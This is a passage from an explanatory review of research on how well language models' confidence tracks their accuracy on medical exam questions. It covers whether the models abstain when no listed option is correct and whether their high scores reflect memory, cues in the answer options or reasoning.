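| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5's stated confidence was hardly better calibrated than if it had stated 100% every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better, but the difference between them is too small to matter. Boie and colleagues averaged expected calibration errors from only 100 questions per specialty, so chance accounts for part of each figure.

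Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions on skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Accuracy was also highest for skin and lowest for social and preventive medicine. The spread in ECE may therefore reflect question difficulty, which Boie and colleagues note they did not control for, more than the specialties themselves. Their two measures were accuracy and ECE, so the ranking does not show which model's confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones.

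Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues (2026) published every answer and confidence rating in *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o*, so readers can calculate how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. In August 2025, they gave both models 120 questions from that spring's Polish gastroenterology exam, using GPT-5 with extended reasoning. GPT-5 got 104 right and GPT-4o got 102. Confidence correlated with correctness at 0.28 for GPT-5 and 0.14 for GPT-4o, and the researchers concluded that GPT-5 was better at judging its own answers.

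The AUROCs from their table are 0.68 for GPT-5 and 0.59 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 made only 16 errors, so its AUROC has a margin of about 0.13 either way. The confidence intervals of the two correlations also overlap, so the improvement is plausible but not established. GPT-5 rated 13 answers at 8 or below, and six of them were wrong, but it gave 10 out of 10 to five of its other ten errors. The researchers counted two questions that the exam board had annulled as errors for both models, but leaving them out changes the AUROCs by only about 0.01.

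### An exam that penalises wrong answers

A candidate for specialty training in Spain must take the MIR, an exam that gives three marks for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a blank. If a candidate has probability *p* of being right, the expected gain from answering is

3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1

Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever *p* is above 25%. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (October 2026), Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues tested whether models could raise their scores by using their confidence to decide which questions to leave blank. They ran four open models on 1,552 four-option questions from eight exams. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the number of its chosen option, after rescaling the probabilities of the four numbers to add up to one.

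All four models were overconfident, with average confidence between 0.91 and 0.99 and accuracy between 0.62 and 0.76. But their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the three larger models and 0.76 for the smallest.

To decide when a model should leave a blank on one exam, the researchers sorted its answers on the other seven exams into ten groups by confidence. They used each group's accuracy to estimate *p* for new answers with similar confidence. Even the least confident group was right between 29% and 47% of the time, so the rule was to answer every question, and leaving blanks gained nothing for any of the four models on any of the eight exams. In Gemma-3-27B's least confident group, accuracy was 38.7%, so each answer earned 0.55 marks on average, which a blank would have lost.

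The zero gain therefore results from the exam's mild penalty and does not mean that the confidence is worthless. If a right answer gains *a* points and a wrong one loses *b*, answering raises the expected score when the probability *p* of being right exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold would be 90%, and Gemma-3-27B should then decline to answer the questions on which it is least confident.

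The models were also not noticeably less confident in correct answers when some of their reasoning was clinically unsound. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked the models to explain why they rejected each option, and had another model compare the explanations with physicians' commentaries. Between 13% and 38% of correct answers came with at least one unsound reason for rejecting a wrong option. No physician checked the grading, and the researchers found that the grading model sometimes marked a sound reason as wrong.

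Candidates took the most recent exam, the 2025 exam, in January 2026. All four models had been released by then, so none of them could have seen its questions in training.

| Model | Accuracy, 2018–2024 | Accuracy, 2025 | ECE, 2018–2024 | ECE, 2025 | AUROC, 2018–2024 | AUROC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.6% | 76.8% | 0.234 | 0.222 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| MedGemma-27B | 72.9% | 77.8% | 0.214 | 0.163 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
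| Qwen3-14B | 75.2% | 78.9% | 0.221 | 0.186 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6% | 65.5% | 0.297 | 0.261 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

AUROC rose on the new exam for all four models, though the increase was statistically clear only for the two Qwen models. It should have fallen if the models' confidence had been informative only because they remembered some of the older questions. But the new exam had only 194 scored questions and may have been easier, so the result doesn't rule out some memorisation of the older ones.

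### Hard tests and easy tests

People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in eleven models on six sets of non-medical questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, where their average accuracy was 58.6%, but all except the smallest were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

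These tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one in which only the difficulty changes. They gave models a person's sex and age, then asked them to guess the age at death and say how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. The real probability comes from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. Within twenty years, average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%.

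Confidence rose by 46 points while the real probability of a correct answer rose by 82. When confidence responds this weakly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if the model is not overconfident in general. Michael and colleagues attribute at least part of the effect to this statistical pattern.

Overconfidence rose with difficulty much more in some models than in others. On a scale where 0 means that confidence tracks difficulty fully and 1 means that it doesn't change at all, Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The average was 0.73 for six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models. But the models were estimating survival from life tables, which is partly a calculation, so reasoning may help less when a model has to judge whether it remembers a medical fact correctly.

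*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that twelve models were all more overconfident on hard tasks than on standard ones. The GPT model's confidence went from 11 points above its accuracy to 37 above, and the Claude model's went from 3 points below to 20 above. Earlier work summarised in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) suggests that small models may be overconfident on both easy and hard tasks.

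The medical results fit the effect only loosely. The specialty with the lowest accuracy on MedMCQA had the worst calibration, as expected. But GPT-5 was still overconfident on the Polish exam, where it rated its confidence 9.4 out of 10 on average and got 87% of its answers right. Models don't switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at a fixed accuracy, and GPT-4o's opposite results in the two older studies show how much the request can affect which one occurs.

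### Better self-knowledge or fewer mistakes?

Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall just because a model makes fewer mistakes, and this accounts for most of the apparent progress in the study by Naderi and colleagues. When a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. That difference was 0.099 for o1-preview, which had a reported ECE of 0.100, and 0.146 for GPT-4o, which had a reported ECE of 0.148.

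Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that the better calibration may just reflect higher accuracy. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, support this. They point out that five models beat 0.25, the score for giving every answer 50% confidence. But the best of them, o1-preview, scored 0.157, slightly worse than the score of about 0.150 for giving every answer 82% confidence.

On the Spanish exam, too, each model's ECE improved between the older exams and the 2025 exam almost entirely because its scores rose. Average confidence barely changed. MedGemma-27B's accuracy rose by 4.9 points and its ECE fell by 5.1. For the other three models, the two changes also matched in size to within half a point.

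Calibration can also improve because a model becomes less confident about everything. MedGemma-27B is a version of Gemma-3-27B with extra medical training. Over all eight exams, it was 4.7 points less confident and 2.3 points less accurate than Gemma-3-27B, which lowered its ECE by 0.026. Its AUROC was almost the same, so it was no better at identifying its own errors.

Researchers can produce a similar improvement without retraining. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a November study of two open models, found that both were strongly overconfident and that adjusting a single temperature removed most of the calibration error. Leaving out the least confident answers still helped substantially only for the more accurate model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der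 Wense (2026) found that models' confidence was up to 26% higher for their own answers than for identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. Such corrections are useful when confidence needs to match accuracy on average, but they do not necessarily make wrong answers easier to find.

AUROC is a better test of self-knowledge, but it also depends somewhat on accuracy, because weak models make more lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows exactly which questions it can answer and guesses among four options on the rest. Its lucky guesses have the same confidence as its wrong answers, so even this ideal model can't separate them. If *g* is the share of its right answers that were lucky guesses, then

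highest possible AUROC = 1 − *g*/2

The limit on AUROC is 0.61 at 30% accuracy, 0.89 at 60% and 0.98 at 89%. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of medical image questions, reports AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51 for every method on a test where models got about 20% right. Most of those right answers may have been guesses, and confidence would do little to separate lucky guesses from wrong answers.

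A drop in lucky guesses doesn't explain all of the improvement in AUROC on MedQA. In tests by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-3.5 got 60% of the questions right and GPT-4o got 89%. The highest AUROC an ideal model could reach rises by 0.09 between those accuracies, but the AUROC of stated confidence rose by 0.18 and that of letter probability by 0.17. GPT-4o therefore seems to have had more usable information about its errors than GPT-3.5. Some of this could come from memorised MedQA questions, which a model would answer correctly and with near certainty.

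Progress has not been steady. In the gastroenterology study, o1-preview was the most accurate of the 48 models, but its AUROC of 0.58 was below GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 was 15 points less accurate.

None of these studies measured discrimination on licensing questions for a frontier model released in 2026. The closest is a small experiment in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, August 2026). Nazzal wrote 45 artificial cases in which a model had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression, and presented each with three different prompts. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92, much higher than on the Polish exam, but it made only about six errors in 108 scored trials, and some of those may have been on the same case with different prompts.

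GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined. Its average confidence was only 78.6%, so it was clearly underconfident on an easy test. Its confidence varied with the strength of the evidence and the quality of the information, but the test can't show whether it would also have been lower for wrong answers.

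## Whether a model notices that a question has no correct answer

A model can pass a licensing exam without recognising when it has no good answer. Every question has a correct option, and the USMLE doesn't deduct points for wrong answers. The Spanish MIR does, but the penalty is too small to make leaving a question blank worthwhile. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a radiology test with a harsher rule, under which a confident wrong answer loses as many points as a confident right answer gains, and "I don't know" scores zero. Claude Fable 5 led on the main measure, although Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy.

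Researchers who work with licensing questions usually remove the correct option and let the model abstain, which means declining all the remaining options. They count any other choice as a mistake.

### Questions with the correct option removed

Here is the earlier question about anaemia, shortened and altered in this way. The last option follows the wording in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026).

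> A 61-year-old man with worsening kidney failure is tired and has low haemoglobin. His red blood cells look normal in size and colour. What is the most likely cause of his anaemia?
>
> (A) Antibodies against his red cells
> (B) Bleeding from the bowel
> (C) Lack of vitamin B12
> (D) Leukaemia
> (E) None of the other answers is correct

The right choice is now E. To reach it, a model has to work out that the man lacks erythropoietin and then notice that this answer is not listed. In another version, Afrasyab removed the patient's history and kept only the final question and the options. The right choice was then an added option, that there was not enough information.

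The best-known test of this kind is MetaMedQA, a modified version of MedQA that Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) presented in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. Models must give a confidence score with each answer, and the test includes unanswerable questions and questions that no longer have a correct option. Griot and colleagues compared twelve models on confidence-based accuracy, which relates correctness to stated confidence, and on two kinds of recall. Missing-answer recall is the share of questions without a correct option that the model identifies as such, and unknown recall is the share of unanswerable questions that it identifies as unanswerable.

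All twelve models did well on ordinary questions and poorly on these measures. They often answered confidently when the correct option was missing. Griot and colleagues concluded that models lack essential metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The paper came out in January 2025, so its results describe models from 2024 or earlier.

Recall has a weakness as a measure, because a model that always answered "none of these" would have a missing-answer recall of 100%. Researchers therefore need to offer the same way out on questions that still have their correct option, and look at the difference:

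gain = abstention rate with the answer removed − abstention rate with the answer present

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test of eight recent models on Arctic science, shows why abstention rates should be compared with and without the correct answer. With the correct answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions and ChatGPT Astra on 63.0%. Removing the answer raised the models' abstention rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. On the altered questions alone, Astra would have seemed far more aware of its limits than Sol, but the missing answer did not cause most of its abstentions.

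### What improved with a newer model

In May 2026, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* reported a reanalysis of MetaMedQA with two OpenAI models. It treats metacognition as several abilities that a model can have or lack separately. The fourth row below, calculated from the accuracies, gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy.

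| Measure on 1,373 questions | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| Brier score at constant confidence | 0.246 | 0.128 |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Missing-answer recall | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unknown recall | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5's confidence ratings improved on the older model's by more than its higher accuracy would explain. The older model's Brier score was worse than it would have been if the model had given every answer the same confidence, while GPT-5.5's was slightly better. GPT-5.5's AUROC is also high, but it was calculated on a mix of ordinary and altered questions and may differ on licensing questions alone.

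GPT-5.5 still failed to notice about a third of the missing answers and 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was still high. Part of the gain in missing-answer recall probably comes from better medical knowledge, since a model that doesn't know the right answer can hardly tell that it is missing. The comparison is also between a small, cheap model and a much larger one from a later generation, so it is weak evidence of how fast the best models have improved.

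The case for separate abilities is weaker than the title suggests. GPT-5.5 did better than the older model on every measure, which a single underlying ability would also produce. The best evidence for separate abilities in these figures is that the older model did better on unanswerable questions than on missing answers, while GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Clearer evidence comes from a study in which a better-calibrated model abstained less.

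### Good calibration without abstention

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 MedMCQA questions in August 2026. They replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", put it in a random position, and asked the models to give their confidence in each choice. The last column shows the percentage of all 500 questions on which a model chose a wrong option with confidence above 80%.

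| Model | Accuracy, answer present | Confidence, answer present | Abstained, answer removed | Confidence, answer removed | Confidently wrong, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

(The figures for the fifth model, Llama 3, contradict each other, with more confident errors than errors.)

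GPT-5 was the best calibrated of these models on the ordinary questions, yet it abstained only half as often as GPT-4o. Its confidence did fall by 12 points when the correct answer was removed, compared with 5 for GPT-4o. About 23% of GPT-5's wrong choices had confidence above 80%, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 seems to have detected the problem and picked an option anyway. The paper's conclusion that confidence is largely insensitive to the loss of information fits GPT-4o and Mistral much better than GPT-5.

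The experiment removed only the correct option and kept all the patient's details, although the paper's subtitle mentions missing clinical information. For a model that knew the answer, "insufficient information" was not really true either, so the wording of that option may explain some of the low abstention.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) did remove the clinical details, using GPT-4.1-mini to delete the key facts from MedQA and AMBOSS questions. The deletions generally left models less uncertain than one might expect, and adding an option to abstain affected their uncertainty much more. The researchers measured uncertainty as the number of options a model would have to keep to include the right one 90% of the time. An extra option can raise that number by itself, so the comparison may somewhat understate the relative effect of the deletions.

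When Afrasyab removed the whole patient history from 300 MedQA questions, four recent models still chose a medical answer on 9% to 22% of them. The rate was 86% to 92% on MedMCQA, but Afrasyab rightly discounts this result because those questions are short and can often be answered without a history.

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) present MedQAbstain, a benchmark that removes the correct option from standard medical questions and adds "I abstain". The prompt describes abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. They varied how hard the wrong options were to reject and what kind of input the model received, and they also collected stated confidence. Leading models rarely abstained in any condition, even when the question itself was hidden.

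Recognising that a question is missing takes no medical knowledge, so a lack of it can't explain that last result. The models may have treated the task as choosing a medical option, whatever else was on the list.

### Obedience to the exam format

A model that fails to abstain may only be following the conventions of an exam, in which case the failure reveals little about whether it knows its limits. This is plausible because licensing questions usually ask for the "most likely" cause or the "best" next step. Once the erythropoietin option is removed from the anaemia question, bleeding from the bowel is arguably the most likely cause among those left. A model that picks it may know that it isn't the real cause.

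Changing the instructions is a direct way to test whether a model notices that a question has no correct answer. Other researchers have replaced the correct option to detect pattern matching, but the studies below differ in how plainly their instructions allowed the model to abstain.

| Study | Questions, with the correct option removed | What the prompt conveyed | Wrong option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
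| Handler and colleagues | 250 from MedQA | Choose the best answer, or abstain if none is appropriate | 55–81% |
| Handler and colleagues | The same | Abstain when uncertain | 29–65% |
| Afrasyab | 300 from MedQA | One option may mean that the answer is not listed | 8–16% |
| Kim and Jung | Mathematics the model had already solved | Wrong choices lose points | 22–76% |
| Kim and Jung | The same | Abstain if no option is valid | 9–46% |

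Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, told five models that they could abstain, but the models still chose a wrong option on an average of 71% of the altered MedQA questions. A prompt that encouraged them to abstain when uncertain reduced this to 47%. The test also included 250 unaltered questions to check whether the models had merely become more reluctant to answer. Grok 3 improved the most, from 75% to 29%, but it also lost accuracy on the unaltered questions. The other four lost only about one point on average, so most of their improvement came from recognizing when no option was correct.

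The rates in Afrasyab's study are much lower. Claude Opus 4.8 chose a wrong option on 16% of the questions, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, did so on 81% in the study by Handler and colleagues. The change of version is unlikely to account for all of that difference. GPT-5.5 overlooked 32% of missing answers in the MetaMedQA reanalysis and 14% in Afrasyab's study. The questions were different, but the explicit hint and the ready-made option probably helped.

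Some of the remaining errors may be correct answers, because when MedQA's official answer is wrong or is not the only correct one, removing it usually leaves a correct option in place. Based on the review by Saab and colleagues, a perfect model would appear to fail on up to about 3.6% of altered questions for this reason. Gemini 3.5 Flash's error rate was 8%, not far above that. However, Afrasyab never offered the "none" option on questions that still had their correct answer, so a general tendency to choose "none" could explain some of the good results.

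*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice mathematics questions with the correct option removed. It counted only questions that a model had answered correctly every time before the removal, to separate failure to abstain from ignorance of the subject. Telling models to abstain when no listed option was valid cut Gemini 3.0 Flash's wrong choices from 31% to 9% and GPT-5-mini's from 24% to 13%. With the same instruction, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10% of its questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19%.

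Raising the penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points made almost no difference, but models could respond this way without being indifferent to risk. A right answer earns four points, so under the rule from the Spanish exam, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 11% with the smallest penalty and 33% with the largest. The penalty should therefore affect only answers whose chance of being right lies between those values. Whatever the penalty, a model that is sure its result is missing from the list should abstain, and a model that is sure of a wrong option should choose it.

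Noticing that no option is correct may also be easier in mathematics, because a model can check whether its calculated result is in the list. In a set of 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42% of those it had previously solved.

The wording of the option to abstain matters too. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, replaced the correct answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On difficult published cases, GPT-5.2 chose these about 50%, 25% and 20% of the time. Guo and colleagues suggest that models avoid options that give them less authority. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that "I don't know" is the wrong choice for a model that knows the diagnosis but can't find it in the list. Guo and colleagues also argue that the reluctance to abstain is an inherent bias, because the trends stayed stable in preliminary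 tests with other instructions. But rates can change a great deal while a trend stays stable, as they did in the studies by Handler and colleagues and by Kim and Jung.

The exam format can also make a model abstain when it has no reason to. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" as an option hardly affected three models' results on MedQA. On true/false questions, the same change lowered accuracy by 20 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, often on questions they had previously answered correctly.

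The format therefore explains much, but not all, of the failure to abstain. Models also answer too readily in open conversation, which has no lettered options. Handler and colleagues gave the same five models patient questions that lacked necessary context but contained no sign of danger. Without the safety prompt, the models gave specific guidance on 73% to 96% of these questions when they should have asked for more information. When the situation was visibly urgent, the rate was 5% to 36%.

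AI models graded those conversations, and such graders can be lenient. In Afrasyab's separate test of conversations with missing details, four AI graders each approved between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 replies, while the stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52%. Results on multiple-choice questions also don't reliably predict how a model behaves in conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 chose wrong options on MedQA more often than any other model Handler and colleagues tested, but it was the least likely to go along with questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe advice.

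## Whether high scores come from memory, test-taking cues or reasoning

A model's accuracy on licensing questions shows how often it picks the option in the answer key, but not how it chooses that option. A model that remembers test questions from its training data could answer them correctly and with justified confidence, then do worse on new questions without becoming less confident. Researchers have found little evidence that models can recite licensing questions. They have found stronger evidence that models depend on the answer options, although several of those experiments also made the questions harder.

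### Four ways to reach a right answer

Suppose the question about the man with kidney failure and anaemia came from a real exam. A model could get it right in four ways:

- It may have seen the question and its answer in training, and recall the answer.
- It may have learned from textbooks that damaged kidneys make too little erythropoietin.
- It may use cues in the options. Four of the five can cause anaemia in anyone, while a lack of erythropoietin points to the kidneys, so a practised test-taker would guess that the question was written around it.
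- It may work through the case. Normal-looking red cells count against a lack of vitamin B12, which makes them large, and against long-term bleeding, which tends to make them small.

Memory, test-taking cues and reasoning can overlap, since reasoning through a case requires knowing some facts. Only memory of the questions themselves inflates a score in the strict sense that the model would do worse on new questions of the same kind. Medical facts are what the exam is meant to test. Cues will also help on the next multiple-choice exam, and human candidates use them too, but doctors don't get a list of possible answers when they see a patient. A score that depends on cues is therefore misleading only if it is read as the share of cases a model could solve without answer options.

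*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes memorisation, in which a model reproduces text almost word for word, from comprehension, in which it uses learned associations that survive rewording. It defines reasoning as a search through intermediate steps in which each step depends on the last. It also points out that practice can change what a question tests. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason to solve a fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by association. Commercial question banks hold thousands of licensing-style questions, so the same could happen in medicine even if no test questions leaked.

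### Asking a model to finish the question

In 2023, Nori and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could reproduce exam questions from memory. They cut each question in half, gave GPT-4 the first half, and had it write as much text as the second half contained. With the anaemia question, the prompt might end at "He is not on", and GPT-4 would have to continue with "dialysis" and the right laboratory findings. A program then measured how closely the two texts matched:

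overlap = 2*M* / (*L*₁ + *L*₂)

*M* is the number of matching characters, and *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the lengths of the two texts. If both are 200 characters long and 190 characters match, the overlap is 0.95, which was the threshold for a near-exact match.

GPT-4 reproduced 17% of the questions in SQuAD, a public set of general-knowledge questions, with 99% overlap. It did not reach 50% overlap on any of the official USMLE questions.

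A model that reproduces a question has almost certainly seen it, but Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have seen a question it fails to reproduce. It could have learned to connect a few details of a case with the answer without storing the text word for word. The probe also takes only one continuation per question, so a single different word early on can make the rest diverge from the original. It would miss a question that the model had learned from a candidate's paraphrase.

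Nori and colleagues added that contamination was unlikely because NBME keeps its materials behind a paywall, but this applies only to the self-assessments. They report taking the sample items from files that anyone can download from the USMLE website. GPT-4 scored 86.7% on both sets, so free access to the sample items doesn't seem to have helped it much, though the sets may differ in difficulty.

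Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a similar test in 2026 on twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus. Each model had to complete 180 questions from their first halves, once when told the benchmark's name and once when told only that the text was a medical exam question. Naming the benchmark should have helped a model retrieve any text it had memorized. The average similarity to the real ending was practically the same with the name (22.4 out of 100) as without it (22.3), and only 14 of 4,320 attempts produced a near-verbatim ending. Current models evidently can't recite these questions on request, but this test has the same limitations as the older one.

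### Rebuilding a question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed the twelve models only the answer options for 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets (a set of USMLE-style practice cases) and asked them to write each question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each attempt matched the original.

Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, 9.3%. On the ordinary multiple-choice test, the models averaged 88.4% accuracy on the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% on the rest. This 7.4-point gap is consistent with memory helping.

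GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93.2% on the questions it could rebuild and 88.6% on the others. Even if memory explains that whole gap, it added only 1.2 points to the model's overall score of 89.8%. For every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly but could not rebuild, at 56% to 71% of the set. The 1.2-point estimate is not an upper limit on the effect of memory, however, because a model may remember the answer to a question it can't rebuild.

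The opposite error is also possible, because a model can rebuild a question it has never seen. The wording of the anaemia question is invented, so no model can have memorised it, but a model could guess much of the question from its options. They are all causes of anaemia, and one of them, a lack of erythropoietin, suggests a patient with failing kidneys. A model that wrote "What causes anaemia in chronic kidney failure?" would probably get credit for rebuilding the question.

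The harder part is guessing which option is the answer. If a model picked one of four options at random and always wrote the right question for it, it would succeed 25% of the time, which is about the rate of the best models. Real models won't always write the right question, but they can often do better than chance at spotting the answer from the options alone. A model could therefore succeed 25% of the time without remembering any of the questions.

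The study's supplement supports this reading. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 of the successful reconstructions. Both runs classed 107 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This evidence is weakened by the prompt, which had told the models to write a minimal question and not to invent details about the patient.

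In a more informative check, reported in the supplement, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question and found that those that could rebuild it were hardly more likely to answer it correctly (odds ratio 1.07, *p* = 0.43). The 7.4-point gap therefore comes from differences between questions. Some questions are probably easier both to answer and to rebuild. But this comparison would not detect memorisation if all the models had memorised the same widely copied questions, because that would also be a difference between questions.

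The main text also reports that the gap roughly doubles, to 14.5 points, when models must answer without seeing the options. This doesn't show that memory matters more once the cues are gone, because the gap hardly changes when measured in odds. The odds of a right answer are 1.79 times as high for rebuilt questions when the options are visible (88.4% against 81.0%) and 1.81 times as high when they are hidden (62.9% against 48.4%). The gap in points is smaller with the options visible mainly because scores near 90% leave less room for a difference.

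### Taking the options away

Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to answer the same questions in their own words, the largest effect in the study. Every model lost at least 23 points. On MedQA, the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, dropped from 94.7% to 76.5%. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects the ability to use the answer options.

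Blind guessing accounts for only a small part of the drop. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

A score of 82.3% gives *k* = 76.4%, so removing the lucky guesses lowers the score by about six points. If the model can instead always narrow an unfamiliar question down to two options, *k* is 64.6%, still 14 points above the accuracy without options.

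Part of the remaining drop comes from questions that are too vague to answer reliably without their options. One MedMCQA question asks only for "the true statement" about a type of milk tooth. Many statements about that tooth are true, so without the options a model has to guess which one the examiner had in mind. MedMCQA scores fell by 36 points on average, compared with 29 on MedQA, where the questions describe a patient and usually ask for something specific.

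Grading may also have lowered the models' scores. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each free-text answer with the key, and an independent expert, a veterinarian, reviewed 50 of its verdicts. The expert agreed with all 25 rejections in the sample, but up to about 11% of all rejections could be wrong (the one-sided 95% limit). Correcting that many would raise average accuracy by five or six points. A larger problem is that a medically reasonable answer can differ from the key. When a question asks for the best next step, several steps may be defensible, and the printed options normally rule out all but one.

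The models also produced much less text when they had no options. The study's cost table lists the total number of tokens, including the prompts, from which one can work out an average per question:

| Model | Tokens per question, options shown | Tokens per question, options hidden | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 1,810 | 210 | 40.0 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 1,620 | 180 | 37.6 points |
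| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5,730 | 530 | 36.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,690 | 390 | 32.6 points |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 2,620 | 1,950 | 28.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,620 | 490 | 23.9 points |

The first column includes 500 questions with longer prompts from another benchmark, but these can't explain a ninefold difference. The three models whose token use fell most steeply also lost the most accuracy. Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode in the multiple-choice test, but its token count suggests that it used that mode little or not at all without the options. GPT-5.6 Luna is an exception, since it used two-thirds fewer tokens and still lost the least accuracy. Even so, the experiment probably removed some of the models' written reasoning along with the options, and the 31-point drop reflects both.

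Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models with medical training rely more on the options than general models do, because the two MedGemma models' scores fell the most. The token counts could also explain the drop. The MedGemma scores are themselves puzzling, since the 4B model got 85.5% on MedQA in this study, while *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports 64.1% for it. The study ran the MedGemma models through an outside company's service, which may have affected their results.

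The study has no human comparison. Doctors would also score lower if they had to produce an answer instead of recognising one, but nobody knows whether they would lose more or less than 31 points on these questions. The experiment does show that a multiple-choice score greatly overstates how often a model's unaided answer will match the answer key.

### Replacing the correct option

Researchers can also keep the multiple-choice format and remove only the correct option. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced it with "None of the other answers" in 100 MedQA questions. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In March and April 2025, the researchers gave six models both versions of those 68 questions and asked them to reason step by step.

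| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

(The paper's text and its table disagree about which of the three models in the third row had which result.)

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same, and that a drop points to pattern matching. The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, which fits this argument. DeepSeek-R1's net loss of six questions is statistically significant only if it lost six and gained none (*p* = 0.03). With seven losses and one gain, the *p*-value would be 0.07.

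But the altered questions are harder even for someone who reasons well. Suppose a doctor has narrowed a case down to two diagnoses and thinks one is somewhat more likely. On the original question, the doctor picks that one and is right. When the altered question leaves it off the list, the doctor must be confident enough in it to reject the other diagnosis, which is still listed, and choose "none". Some loss of accuracy is therefore natural, but we can't tell how much without testing people on the same questions. Models also tend not to choose "none" for reasons connected with the exam format, and a clearer instruction can greatly reduce their errors.

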